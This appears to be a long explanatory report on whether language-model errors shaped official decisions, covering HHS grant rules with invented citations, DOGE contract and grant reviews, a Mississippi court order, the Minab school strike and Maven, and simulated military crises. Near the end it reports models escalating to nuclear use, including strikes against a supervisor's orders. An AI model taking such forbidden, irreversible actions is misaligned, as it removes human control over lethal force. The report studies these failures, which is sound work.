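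The judge did not find that anyone at HHS had used AI, so Techdirt's headline, *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026), overstates the ruling. The use of a language model remains a strong suspicion, because the mixture of invented and corrupted references is typical of model output and the same department had led work on the MAHA report, which also cited nonexistent studies. HHS did not answer The Washington Post's request for comment, according to HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared for Now* (2026).

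HHS printed the false references in the rules, but they probably did not cause the decision. The department had tried to impose many of the same restrictions in July 2025, and another judge had struck that attempt down. At the hearing in the new case, a government lawyer said that the agency had "made a shift" because of the incoming administration. HHS also acknowledged in the notices a "near absence of body literacy education standards nationwide" but still made body literacy compulsory, so a handful of articles probably did not persuade it.

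The requirement to teach body literacy was new in 2026, and the notices cited the doubtful studies on this topic. If the references influenced anything, it was this requirement. Their link to the cancelled grants is even weaker, because the cancellation letters gave a different reason, namely that some teaching materials "normalize adolescent sexual activity".

On 19 August, Cooper blocked HHS from applying the new policy while the case continues. *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) granted only part of what the plaintiffs wanted. It did not restore the cancelled grants, including those in HealthDay's title, because it was unclear whether his court or the Court of Federal Claims had jurisdiction over them. One of the plaintiffs, Planned Parenthood of the Heartland, had already begun to lay off staff. King County in Washington State expected three years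 of research to be largely wasted.

These are serious harms, but they result from the policy change rather than the invented studies. The studies may even have hurt the policy's chances in court, because Cooper treated them as one more sign that HHS lacked evidence. He had plenty of other grounds for the injunction, since HHS had left key terms in the notices undefined, had not acknowledged how far the notices departed from earlier policy, and had ignored evidence against abstinence-only teaching. He would very probably have issued the same injunction if all seven references had been real.

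### Contracts and grants sorted by a model

Staff at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit of the second Trump administration, used language models to classify items that officials might cut.

In June 2025 ProPublica reported on a tool that a DOGE engineer, Sahil Lavingia, had written to review contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for veterans. The tool gave a model roughly the first 2,500 words of each contract and asked whether the contract was "munchable", meaning that the department could do without it. The instructions exempted direct patient care. They also told the model to consider whether the department's own staff could do the work, but gave it no information about their abilities.

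The model valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. It marked more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable". ProPublica found that the department had since cancelled at least two dozen of these, including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research.

That overlap does not prove that the model caused the cancellations. The department had described a review of its contracts by career staff and senior officials, and Lavingia told ProPublica that he would never recommend running his code and simply following its output. Reviewers could have corrected the model's errors if they read each contract in full, but if they looked only at the contracts it had flagged, they would have missed any it wrongly left unflagged and might have accepted many of its flags. Comparing flagged contracts with similar unflagged ones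 would help show whether the flags influenced the cancellations, but this would require the department's full list of cancellations.

DOGE staff also used ChatGPT to review grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds research, museums and documentaries. According to court filings by scholarly associations that sued, the staff entered a short description of each project and asked whether it related "at all" to DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion). They did not define DEI for ChatGPT, and they asked for an answer that began with yes or no and was under 120 characters.

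The grants ChatGPT flagged included one to replace a museum's heating and air-conditioning system. This was a misclassification rather than an invented fact. The question it was given made such errors likely, because almost any humanities project relates in some way to a group of people, and a model given two sentences about a project cannot check what the money is for. The endowment ended more than 1,400 grants. DOGE staff drew up the list, and the acting chairman's name appeared on the termination letters.

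In an early ruling in July 2025, Judge Colleen McMahon in New York issued a preliminary injunction for a class of authors. She found that the government had probably violated the First Amendment by ending grants because of the viewpoints it associated with them. She did not base the ruling on ChatGPT's accuracy. A perfect classifier would have raised the same constitutional problem, since it would have identified disfavoured viewpoints more reliably.

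Officials had decided on deep cuts before anyone consulted ChatGPT, so the cuts as a whole did not depend on its errors, though decisions about individual grants might have. The museum had no obvious connection to DEI, and ChatGPT's yes may have been the only reason to put it on a list of DEI projects. But the endowment ended so many grants that the museum might have lost its funding even if ChatGPT had answered no.

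### A court order with invented facts

On 20 July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued a temporary restraining order that contained a language model's inventions. The order, in Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch, was a short emergency block on a state law that restricts DEI programmes in public education. In a letter to the judge, Grassley (2025), the chairman of the US Senate's judiciary committee, listed the order's mistakes. The order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted the law, made claims the record did not support and referred to declarations by four people who appear nowhere in the case.

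The state pointed out the errors, and Wingate replaced the order. According to ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations*, he at first declined to explain and relied on his power to correct "clerical mistakes". He explained three months later in a letter responding to Grassley, quoted at length in Magnolia Tribune's *Judge Wingate admits mistake in use of AI in drafting order* (2025). A law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search service, to help draft the order, and an early draft had gone onto the public docket without the usual review. Wingate promised that a second clerk would check every draft and that his staff would attach printed copies of all cited cases.

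The replacement order also cited a 1974 decision, Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk, that Mississippi Today could not find. In August 2025 Wingate issued a longer-lasting preliminary injunction against parts of the law. The injunction incorporated the replacement order by reference, according to the later appeal opinion, which is quoted at length in Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026), a partisan column. The citation to a case that apparently does not exist therefore became part of the ruling under appeal.

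On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi, vacated the injunction and ordered the case reassigned to another judge. *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* (Brewer, 2026) reports that during the appeal one of the court's judges asked whether the panel could confidently find that the made-up citations had not swayed Wingate. This is the fourth question of the test, with the burden of proof on those who wanted to keep the injunction. According to News From The States, the plaintiffs' lawyer accepted that the matter was serious but said it was "not as if AI told Judge Wingate to grant" the order.

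Wingate also claimed that the invented material had no bearing on his reasoning. In a passage quoted by PJ Media's *October’s Dishonorable Judicial Conduct Award Goes to a DEI Judge* (2026), the appeals court pointed out that he had never explained why he included the material if it was irrelevant, or why the order was still justified without it.

Wingate's actions are better evidence than his assurance. He removed nearly all the invented material and reached the same result, then reached it again a month later after further proceedings. This is close to the comparison the test requires, but it is imperfect because he had already announced his conclusion publicly, and people tend to defend conclusions they have announced. Still, the invented material probably did not determine his view of the law.

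The model's errors probably did not cause the reversal of the injunction. Stieber (2026), in *Appeals Court Allows Mississippi Ban On DEI, Removes Judge Over AI Use*, quotes the legal grounds. The Supreme Court's decision in Moody requires a court to determine everything a challenged law covers, then compare the unconstitutional applications with the constitutional ones. The challengers win only if the unconstitutional ones substantially outweigh the rest. Judge Wingate had dismissed this comparison as a "supposed" formality. That mistake was reason enough to vacate the injunction, and a judge can make it without using AI.

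The AI-invented material very probably contributed to the judge's removal from the case. In August 2026 the appeals court's clerk told the lawyers to prepare arguments on whether the AI errors were a reason to transfer the case, News From The States reports. The opinion then ordered a new judge because of "extraordinarily grave errors", which included legal errors as well as the inventions. The reassignment may be the best-documented effect of a hallucination on an official decision in any of these cases. The state can enforce the law once the time for requesting a rehearing has passed or the court has refused one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026), but that follows from the legal ruling.

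The table gives the answers for each decision. The Birmingham ban has two rows because the model's two sets of errors reached the advisory group at different times.

| Decision and error | Did a model make an error? | Did it reach the decision-makers? | Did they rely on it? | Would the decision have differed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birmingham ban: invented match | Yes, admitted | Yes, but after the first decision | Possibly, in keeping the ban | Very probably not |
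| Birmingham ban: claims about Amsterdam | Yes, but which claims is not public | Yes, before the decision | Probably | Probably not; uncertain if all inaccuracies are removed |
| HHS grant rules: false references | Suspected | Yes, printed in the rules | As justification | Very probably not |
| Veterans contracts: wrong values and labels | Yes, reported | Probably | Unknown | Unknown; possible for single contracts |
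| Humanities grants: wrong labels | Yes, according to court filings | Yes | Probably, for some grants | Not for the cuts as a whole; possible for single grants |
| Mississippi order: invented facts and case | Yes, admitted | Yes, in the order itself | The judge denies it | Probably not for the order; probably yes for the change of judge |

### If officials had already decided

One objection to these answers is that if officials had already made up their minds, the model's output was only a pretext, and they would have found another without it. On this view, critics should blame the officials, not the software.

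This is largely right for the HHS rules. The policy came from a change of administration, and real references would have served it just as well. It also applies to the Birmingham police report of 24 October, which officers wrote to defend advice the group had already given.

The objection is much weaker for the contract and grant reviews, because a decision to cut spending doesn't settle whose money to cut. When a model sorts two thousand contracts into those to keep and those to drop, its errors can determine who loses funding, even if the total was fixed in advance. A research team that loses its equipment maintenance because a model misread a contract is still harmed, even if another contract would have been cut instead.

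A model's error can also affect a decision when one body uses it to persuade another. By 8 October 2025, the West Midlands commanders were pressing for a review of whether away supporters should attend, but the advisory group had not yet decided. According to the Home Affairs Committee, the group's chair asked the police the next day for a "slightly more clear rationale" because there had been "challenge" to the proposal. The police replied with the letter of 10 October, which included a partly AI-sourced account of Amsterdam. Even if the commanders did not need that account to convince themselves, the group had asked for a clearer rationale and had to judge the proposal by the one it received.

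A model's error can still cause harm when the officials involved had already made their decision. People who want to challenge a decision have to argue against the reasons given for it. If those reasons are invented, they spend their time disproving them while the real motive goes unexamined. The plaintiffs in the HHS case had to search for articles that apparently never existed. Invented reasons also weaken the legal duty to explain decisions, because US courts generally judge an agency by the explanation it gave at the time.

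Language models also make pretexts easier to produce. An official who wanted a respectable reason for cancelling each of a thousand grants once had to pay people to read the files, and some of them might have objected. ChatGPT can write a thousand one-line reasons in an afternoon. That probably makes mass cancellations easier to carry out, though none of these cases shows how many would have failed for lack of staff without a model.

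Officials can also repeat false reasons to the public after a decision. One West Midlands officer told inspectors that the force had taken its key media messages from the report that contained the invented match and the exaggerated account of Amsterdam. In interviews, the police presented the behaviour of Maccabi supporters as the basis for the ban and left out the threats against those supporters. The acting chief constable has since acknowledged that the force's approach damaged its relationship with the Jewish community. Most of that damage came from the ban and the failure to consult local Jewish residents beforehand, but the false account of the supporters made it worse.

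## Language models in military targeting and the Minab school strike

A strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killed more than 150 people on 28 February 2026, most of them children. It is probably the deadliest single incident in which a language model has come under suspicion. Some early commentators blamed Anthropic's language model Claude because it was then part of the Maven Smart System, which US forces were using to plan that day's attacks. The published evidence points instead to an outdated entry in a military database. Analysts, lawyers and commanders accepted the entry, although the building had become a school years earlier.

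### From intelligence record to strike

The military calls the sequence from intelligence to a launched weapon a "kill chain". Former military leaders told Albergotti (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, 2026) that the Minab site would have been a deliberate target, meaning one that planners select in advance.

A deliberate target begins as a database record. Analysts study satellite pictures, informants' reports and other intelligence, then record the site's location and a classification such as "naval base". US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs US operations in the Middle East, has built up its target list over decades. Staff assemble a file on each site, military lawyers examine it and commanders approve it. Military experts told Albergotti that the Minab site would have come off the list if anyone had identified it as a school.

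When a war approaches, planners rank the targets and match each one with a weapon. In the last 24 to 48 hours, reviewers look at the targets again. If they notice something odd, they can ask for an image-recognition program to compare old and new satellite pictures. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had asked for this before the Minab strike.

A language model could help with any of these steps, and could add a different error at each one.

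| Step | Possible task for a language model | Error it could add |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence record | Summarise reports about a site | Omit the one report that mentions a school |
| Target file | Draft a description of the site and its military value | Include a function that no report supports |
| Ranking | Compare files and propose an order of attack | Move a site up because its file is strongly worded |
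| Legal and command review | Shorten the file for a lawyer or commander | Turn "probably a base" into "a base" |
| Final check | Search recent reports for changes | Miss a change because the search was incomplete |

An omission is probably the hardest of these errors to catch, because the summary gives the reviewer no reason to look for a report it leaves out. An error in the source data can also pass through every step, even if the model does each task correctly.

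### Claude's reported role in Maven

In the most specific public description of Claude's work in Maven, Albergotti says Claude quickly scans and summarises relevant documents. Maven as a whole does more, and can suggest possible targets. According to heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, a chatbot like Claude apparently played no decisive role in selecting targets, contrary to many early reports.

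The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* makes a much stronger claim, that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. According to CSIS, US forces struck about that many targets that day with Maven's help, so The Decoder may have credited Claude with the output of the whole platform. Other reports refer only to the platform. According to The New Indian Express, The Washington Post reported in March that Maven was generating and prioritising targets. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior US officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Maven's vision models and ranking algorithms could have produced such a target list without Claude.

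The evidence that Maven included Claude during the war is fairly strong, but the claim that Claude's job was to summarise documents is based on unnamed sources. No public evidence shows whether Claude processed any document about the Minab site, what instructions staff gave it, or whether anyone who approved the strike had read text it generated.

Anthropic's models are no longer on the Pentagon's platforms, except for some intelligence uses, according to a BBC report that NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* mentions. Investigating Claude's part in the February strikes would therefore require old logs, which only the government and its contractors are likely to hold.

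### The strike of 28 February

The most detailed official account so far is a report published on 17 September 2026 by the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, which the UN Human Rights Council created in 2022. The mission interviewed 73 people and studied satellite images, videos and evidence about the weapons. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) quotes from the report. YAC News is an activist outlet, but its account agrees with Reuters on the main findings.

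The mission concluded that US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School between 10.30 and 11.30 in the morning, during the school week. The first missile struck the lower floor. A second soon struck the upper floor, where children had moved, and killed many of them. Investigators counted seven detonation points across the school and the naval base next to it.

The mission found that the school building was "the intended point of impact", which rules out a stray missile or spillover from an attack on the base. US forces hit the building they had aimed at, so the error was in the choice of target.

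The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. According to a Reuters article in The Straits Times, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission reported that the US had relied on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site.

This detail affects the explanation of the strike, because the US officials who spoke to Bloomberg said the target came from an old classification. Both accounts could be true, since a report that a commander was at "the naval base" would make an outdated entry for that base look more urgent. But if someone had reported him in the school building itself, the strike would have resulted from two separate errors, and correcting the database might not have prevented it.

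Sources report different death tolls. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) says Minab's general prosecutor gave a final figure of 156 in early April: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and the unborn child of a pregnant teacher. The UN mission's figure is at least 156, according to YAC News. This fits the mission's total of 178 civilians killed in two US strikes, 22 of them in the town of Lamerd, as reported in Hindustan Times' *US strike on Minab school, anti-govt protest crackdown*. Bloomberg puts the toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children.

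Other figures are higher. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, spoke of "a reported 168" dead, according to The Standard's *UN demands justice after Iran school strike*. In March, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported at least 168 deaths, citing UN and Iranian officials. Klare gives more than 170, and Vision of Humanity, a peace research website, gives 175.

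The prosecutor's figure is probably the most reliable, because it is later than the figure of 168 and its categories add up to the total. But it comes from a government that was at war with the US, and the UN figure may rely on it. Airwars, a group that documents civilian casualties, provides a partial check. It spent months reviewing open sources and published the names and ages of the dead. The Associated Press used this record in its investigation, which put the number of schoolchildren killed at more than 100, according to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*.

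### How the school stayed on the target list

Bloomberg's September 2026 investigation explains how the school became a target, based on interviews with more than two dozen anonymous current and former US officials. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* recounts what they said at length.

The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval unit of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. US planners gave IRGC naval sites high priority because the IRGC's navy could disrupt shipping in the Persian Gulf. The US military's main intelligence database listed the site as an IRGC facility, and nobody changed the entry after the school opened.

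The school's separation from the base was visible in satellite images. Bloomberg reports that the walls and entrances separating the two were finished by 2017. Amnesty International, which Livingstone cites, dates the wall to between 2013 and 2016. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings.

In 2019 at least one US analyst noticed the changes and noted them in a system that was not connected to the main database, so anyone who looked up the site in the main database still found an IRGC facility. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, describes a note by one analyst, while NDTV refers to several analysts. In both accounts, the US government had the information seven years before the strike, but it did not reach the people who chose targets.

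The New York Times reported in June that targeting officials had used seven-year-old satellite pictures that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's dates, since a picture from 2019 should have shown the football pitch that was there in 2018. Perhaps the pictures were older than reported or not sharp enough, or officials looked at the school without recognising it. New pictures would have helped if the old ones were outdated or unclear, but not necessarily if officials failed to recognise the school.

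Planners also had little time. The New Indian Express reports that diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the attack, and staff had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets. US forces then struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that haste can cause errors. She contrasted rushing to hit pre-planned targets in an operation the US chose to start with responding to an attack, when there is no time to plan.

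The Minab site went into Maven with other potential targets and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders then reviewed the proposed targets. Officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry said confidence in the site's military classification remained high throughout. The reviewers apparently all started from the same wrong entry, so their agreement was not independent evidence that the entry was correct.

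Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people, and CENTCOM's team had shrunk from ten to one. These teams' job was to look for civilians, but none of their specialists reviewed the Minab site. Such a review was not mandatory, and officials said only that it could have reduced the risk. One person had almost no chance of checking 1,000 targets in a few days. Even the old team of ten would have had 100 targets each, so it might have missed the school.

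Officials also told Bloomberg that some CENTCOM personnel had relied too heavily on the AI in Maven, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. If this account is right, the personnel showed automation bias. It is unclear why they expected this of the AI. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that users of such tools often come to understand them differently from what is in the contract.

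### Denials, delays and repairs

Palantir told Bloomberg that the data in Maven and the job of spotting gaps in the intelligence were not its responsibility, and that nothing pointed to a failure of its software. This is consistent with Bloomberg's reporting on the origin of the error, because the wrong classification came from the military's own database. The statement does not explain why some users believed that Maven checked for such errors, or whether anyone had told them that it did not.

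CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, has said that AI helps personnel process vast amounts of information quickly while humans decide what to attack and when. Nothing published contradicts this in the case of Minab, and the officials who spoke to Bloomberg did not claim that software had ordered the strike. They complained that the people who made the decision had trusted the software too much, which Cooper's statement does not address.

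The US has not officially accepted responsibility for the strike. Reuters was the first to report that an initial internal investigation had found that US forces were likely responsible. Cooper later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. President Trump at first suggested Iran was to blame. In June he said nobody had attacked the school on purpose, and in July he told Fox News he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what happened.

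The Pentagon began a fuller inquiry in March. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a July CNN report that the department delayed an intelligence review of the strike. By October, officials said the inquiry had been nearly complete for several months, but advisers to Hegseth had told staff that the report would not be published until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that both houses of Congress were considering provisions to force the report's release. The House version would give the Pentagon 30 days after completing the inquiry to submit the report to a committee, so the deadline would not start while the Pentagon considered the inquiry open. When Bloomberg asked about Minab again in November, a Pentagon official cited an ongoing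 investigation.

CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by The Yeshiva World. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts determine whether a building is military or civilian. Analysts also receive more information from public sources about civilian activity near a target, and CENTCOM has strengthened the rules for reviewing planned targets before a strike.

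These changes directly address the reported causes. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, so a search of public sources could have revealed it. Maven now does at least part of what some users had wrongly assumed it did. But it still cannot correct the authoritative databases. If someone removes a flagged school from one target list but the old entry stays in the database, the school could return to a later list. The new checks also give users more reason to rely on Maven, which helps only if the checks work. CENTCOM has not published how many outdated entries they catch.

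### The kind of failure

On present evidence, the Minab strike resulted from an error in the source data and from overreliance on the records and software that passed it on. The site's classification had once been correct, but people failed to update it, stored the evidence against it in another system and relied on the outdated classification. Nobody has shown that Claude hallucinated, for example by inventing something about the site in a summary or target file.

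Albergotti's headline, which blames humans rather than AI, is therefore right about the origin of the error. But his article appeared in March, six months before officials told Bloomberg about the reliance on Maven, and "not AI" now looks too strong. NDTV's headline, which puts an "AI 'Kill Chain'" behind the strike, overstates AI's role, because the same chain of reviews could have approved the target without it.

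A language model could still have contributed. If staff asked Claude to summarise what was known about the site, the summary could have omitted a sign that it was a school. The summary probably could not have included the analysts' remarks from 2019, unless Maven had access to the separate system that held them. A model could also have helped move the site up the ranking. No published evidence supports either possibility.

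Maven may also have contributed to the strike without making an error. If CSIS is right about Maven's tenfold effect, US forces using the older methods might have struck about 100 targets that day, and planners might have left Minab for later or had more time to examine it. But IRGC naval sites were high on the list, so the school might still have been among the first 100. Whether it would have been depends on the site's rank, which is not public.

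The Pentagon's report could settle much of this, particularly if it includes the site's ranking, the drafts of its target file and a log of what staff asked Maven about the site.

### A test with pictures of the same school

In November 2026 Vals, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models, published an experiment on the Minab school. The researchers gave AI models public satellite photographs from 2024 and 2025, when the wall between the school and the base had stood for years, and asked them to identify military targets. The models answered with coordinates or boxes on the picture. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*, an answer counted as marking the school if a box covered the building or a point fell within its outline.

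Each model had 32 trials. Under ordinary instructions, Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 (69 percent), more than any other model. OpenAI's models never marked it.

These rates are rough because there were only 32 trials. A result of 22 is compatible with a true rate of about 50 to 80 percent, and zero with a rate of up to about 10 percent. The scoring rule may also have raised Claude's figure, since a large box around the whole naval base could cover the school. But the gap between 22 and zero is far too wide to be chance. Claude Opus 5.5 usually marked the school, even though a model could do the task without marking it.

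The test does not show what happened in February. Reuters reported that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, almost seven months after the strike. Vals used commercially available models and had no access to the government versions. It also tested image recognition, whereas Claude was reportedly used in Maven to summarise documents. The reported error at Minab began with a database entry, not a model's reading of a photograph. The researchers called their work "a simplified experiment" and left out legal checks, targeting procedures and human oversight.

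Anthropic made the same point about image recognition in its reply, and said that the test did not assess Claude's part in any real military operation. A spokesperson said that the uses in the report were "very clearly" against the company's rules, that Anthropic bans users who do such things, and that it had begun work on further safeguards before the report appeared. According to IBTimes UK, the company also acknowledged that the results were unacceptable. The appeal to its rules is the weakest part of this reply, because a ban on targeting does not help a model distinguish a school from a base, and Anthropic had offered its models to the Pentagon for targeting platforms such as Maven.

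Vals also reported that Anthropic's models had become more prone to military targeting since January 2026. That month, the company revised Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, to be more supportive of national-security uses. Anthropic did not directly respond to questions about this. Given the timing, the revision may be the cause, but successive models also differ in many other ways.

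The results are more relevant to the repairs than to the strike. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make the Minab error, because a deeper look at satellite pictures or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. The Vals test is evidence against the claim about satellite pictures, at least for one leading model with no other information. It did not test internet searches, which are probably the better safeguard. Because the models' results varied so much, any military that wants to use a model to tell civilian buildings from military ones should first test that particular model on known schools and hospitals.

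### Whether AI makes targeting more precise

Advocates of military AI argue that it makes targeting more accurate and so reduces harm to civilians. Albergotti compares it to self-driving cars, which cause some horrific accidents but, in his view, far fewer than human drivers do. The Minab strike gives the comparison some support, because human analysts overlooked information that a computer could have searched in minutes.

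A precise strike can still hit the wrong target. At Minab, US forces hit the building they aimed at, and the precision made the strike deadlier because both missiles struck the school. AI protects civilians only if it improves the choice of target as well as the precision of the strike.

The number of mistakes also depends on the number of strikes. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 percent of an army's targets are mistakes. If it strikes 100 targets, it makes two mistakes. If AI halves the error rate but lets the army strike 1,000 targets, it makes ten. Albergotti himself warns that automation could produce deadly errors at scale. An advocate could reply that a faster campaign saves lives overall by ending a war sooner, but a lower error rate is not evidence that the war would be shorter.

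Direct measurements of accuracy are rare, and the best-known ones are old. Air Force Times, citing Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024, reported that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. Its vision models have very probably improved since then, but the figures contradict any claim that AI was more accurate than people from the start. They measure image recognition, not how well a language model summarises a report.

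Even a correct detection can lead to harm. *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars (Shabibi, 2026), describes an attack in the Syrian village of Barisha in 2019, during the US raid on the leader of Islamic State. Maven's image recognition detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and tore off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle but could not identify who was inside.

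Shabibi focuses mainly on Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven at Baledogle Airbase in December 2017. Maven's models had been trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told the journalist Katrina Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars such as Afghanistan. Shabibi reports that civilian harm increased after Maven arrived and finds no evidence that the software reduced it. The Intercept published the same study under the title *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

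The study cannot establish cause, although its title is easy to read as a causal claim. In 2017 the first Trump administration also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia, and the US then carried out many more. Civilian deaths could have risen for that reason alone, even if Maven had made each strike somewhat safer. A fair test would compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules, but the number of strikes that used Maven's algorithms is classified.

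The study is more useful for challenging advocates' claim that image recognition makes strikes more precise. If it had greatly reduced civilian harm in Somalia, some sign of that should be visible unless the other changes hid it. The military could publish the records that would show the reduction, and until it does, the claim remains unproven. No comparable before-and-after study exists for language models in targeting.

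### Israel's language model and Lavender

In March 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals-intelligence unit, had trained a language model on a vast collection of intercepted Palestinian phone calls and text messages to create a chatbot that could answer analysts' questions about the people under surveillance. According to the reporters' sources, the model was still in training in the second half of 2024. It was unclear whether the unit had used it.

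Such a model works much more directly with raw evidence than Claude reportedly did in Maven. An analyst might ask whether a man has discussed weapons, and the model would have to interpret slang, jokes and half-finished sentences. If it mistook a joke for a threat, the error would be about a particular person, and the analyst could catch it only by checking the original call. Most people in such a collection are likely to be civilians who have never had a chance to correct it.

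Lavender, which press coverage often mentions together with this model, is not a language model. An April 2024 investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Lavender used surveillance data to score residents of Gaza by how likely they were to be militants, and at one stage marked as many as 37,000 people. This is classification, and its typical error is mislabeling a real person. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Intelligence officers told the reporters that Lavender's output had led to deadly strikes, but no comparable testimony links the Unit 8200 language model to a particular attack.

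## How models advise on the use of force

Most of the errors described so far are factual, such as citing a study that doesn't exist or listing a school as a naval base. But a language model can get every fact right and still recommend something reckless or unlawful. If an officer asks how to weaken an enemy brigade, the model might correctly locate the hospital that treats the brigade's wounded and suggest bombing it.

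Checking a model's facts does not catch this kind of failure. An officer who checks the hospital's position on a map will find that the model located it correctly. To reject the advice, the officer has to know the law of war, think through the consequences and notice which options the model left out. There is also often no agreed answer to compare the advice with, because experienced strategists disagree about when to escalate. Researchers therefore study what a model tends to recommend when they repeatedly put it through similar crises.

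### How a simulated crisis works

A researcher invents a crisis and assigns each country in it to a language model. The opening prompt describes the country, its forces and its aims. Each turn, the model reads a summary of events and picks from a fixed list of actions, which may range from peace talks to nuclear attack. A program, or a second model that plays the rest of the world, works out the consequences and supplies the next summary. The researcher repeats the simulation because the same model can choose differently next time.

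To measure escalation, the researcher scores every action in advance, low for a diplomatic protest and high for an invasion. The researcher can then track the average score over time, or count the games in which a model crosses a threshold such as the first use of a nuclear weapon.

Much of the later work builds on *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues. They tested five off-the-shelf models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, in simulations involving cyberattacks and invasions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that all five showed statistically significant escalation at the start. Peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, but most models occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions, sometimes with little warning.

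Those models are long out of date, but the problem persists in newer ones. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 experiment in which Xu and colleagues tested 12 later models, some built to reason at length before answering. Better reasoning did not prevent catastrophic choices, including nuclear strikes that violated a supervisor's orders.

### Nuclear crises between three models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns. The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. They saw a description of each action but not its score.

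Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention, then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The side with the more forceful action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Choosing a nuclear-level action also carried a 5 to 15 percent chance of an "accident" that raised the action by one to three steps.

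The table shows how often each model reached three levels. Each made 14 appearances, because a game against itself counts twice.

| Model | Limited nuclear use or higher | Threat against cities or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne reports that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of games, or 20 of 21, which is probably somewhat too high. He appears to count every action scored at or above limited nuclear use. A threat to destroy cities scores higher than a limited strike, so a game could be counted even if no nuclear weapon was fired. He mentions three such threats made before either side had used a nuclear weapon. Removing three games for these threats would still leave 17 of 21, though accidents may account for some of those.

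Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars were accidents. It had chosen a final warning in one game and a series of tactical strikes in the other, and the accident rule escalated both choices. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

The models also differed in what led them to escalate. Claude escalated steadily to threats against cities and stopped there. GPT-5.2 crossed the nuclear threshold in only one of six appearances when the scenario had no deadline, but in all eight when it had one. Against the other two models, it won none of its four games without a deadline and six of its eight games with one. A safety test without a deadline would have made it look far more restrained than it was. But the deadline may not fully explain the change, because the scenarios with deadlines also had other pressures, such as an imminent enemy first strike or a plot to overthrow the government.

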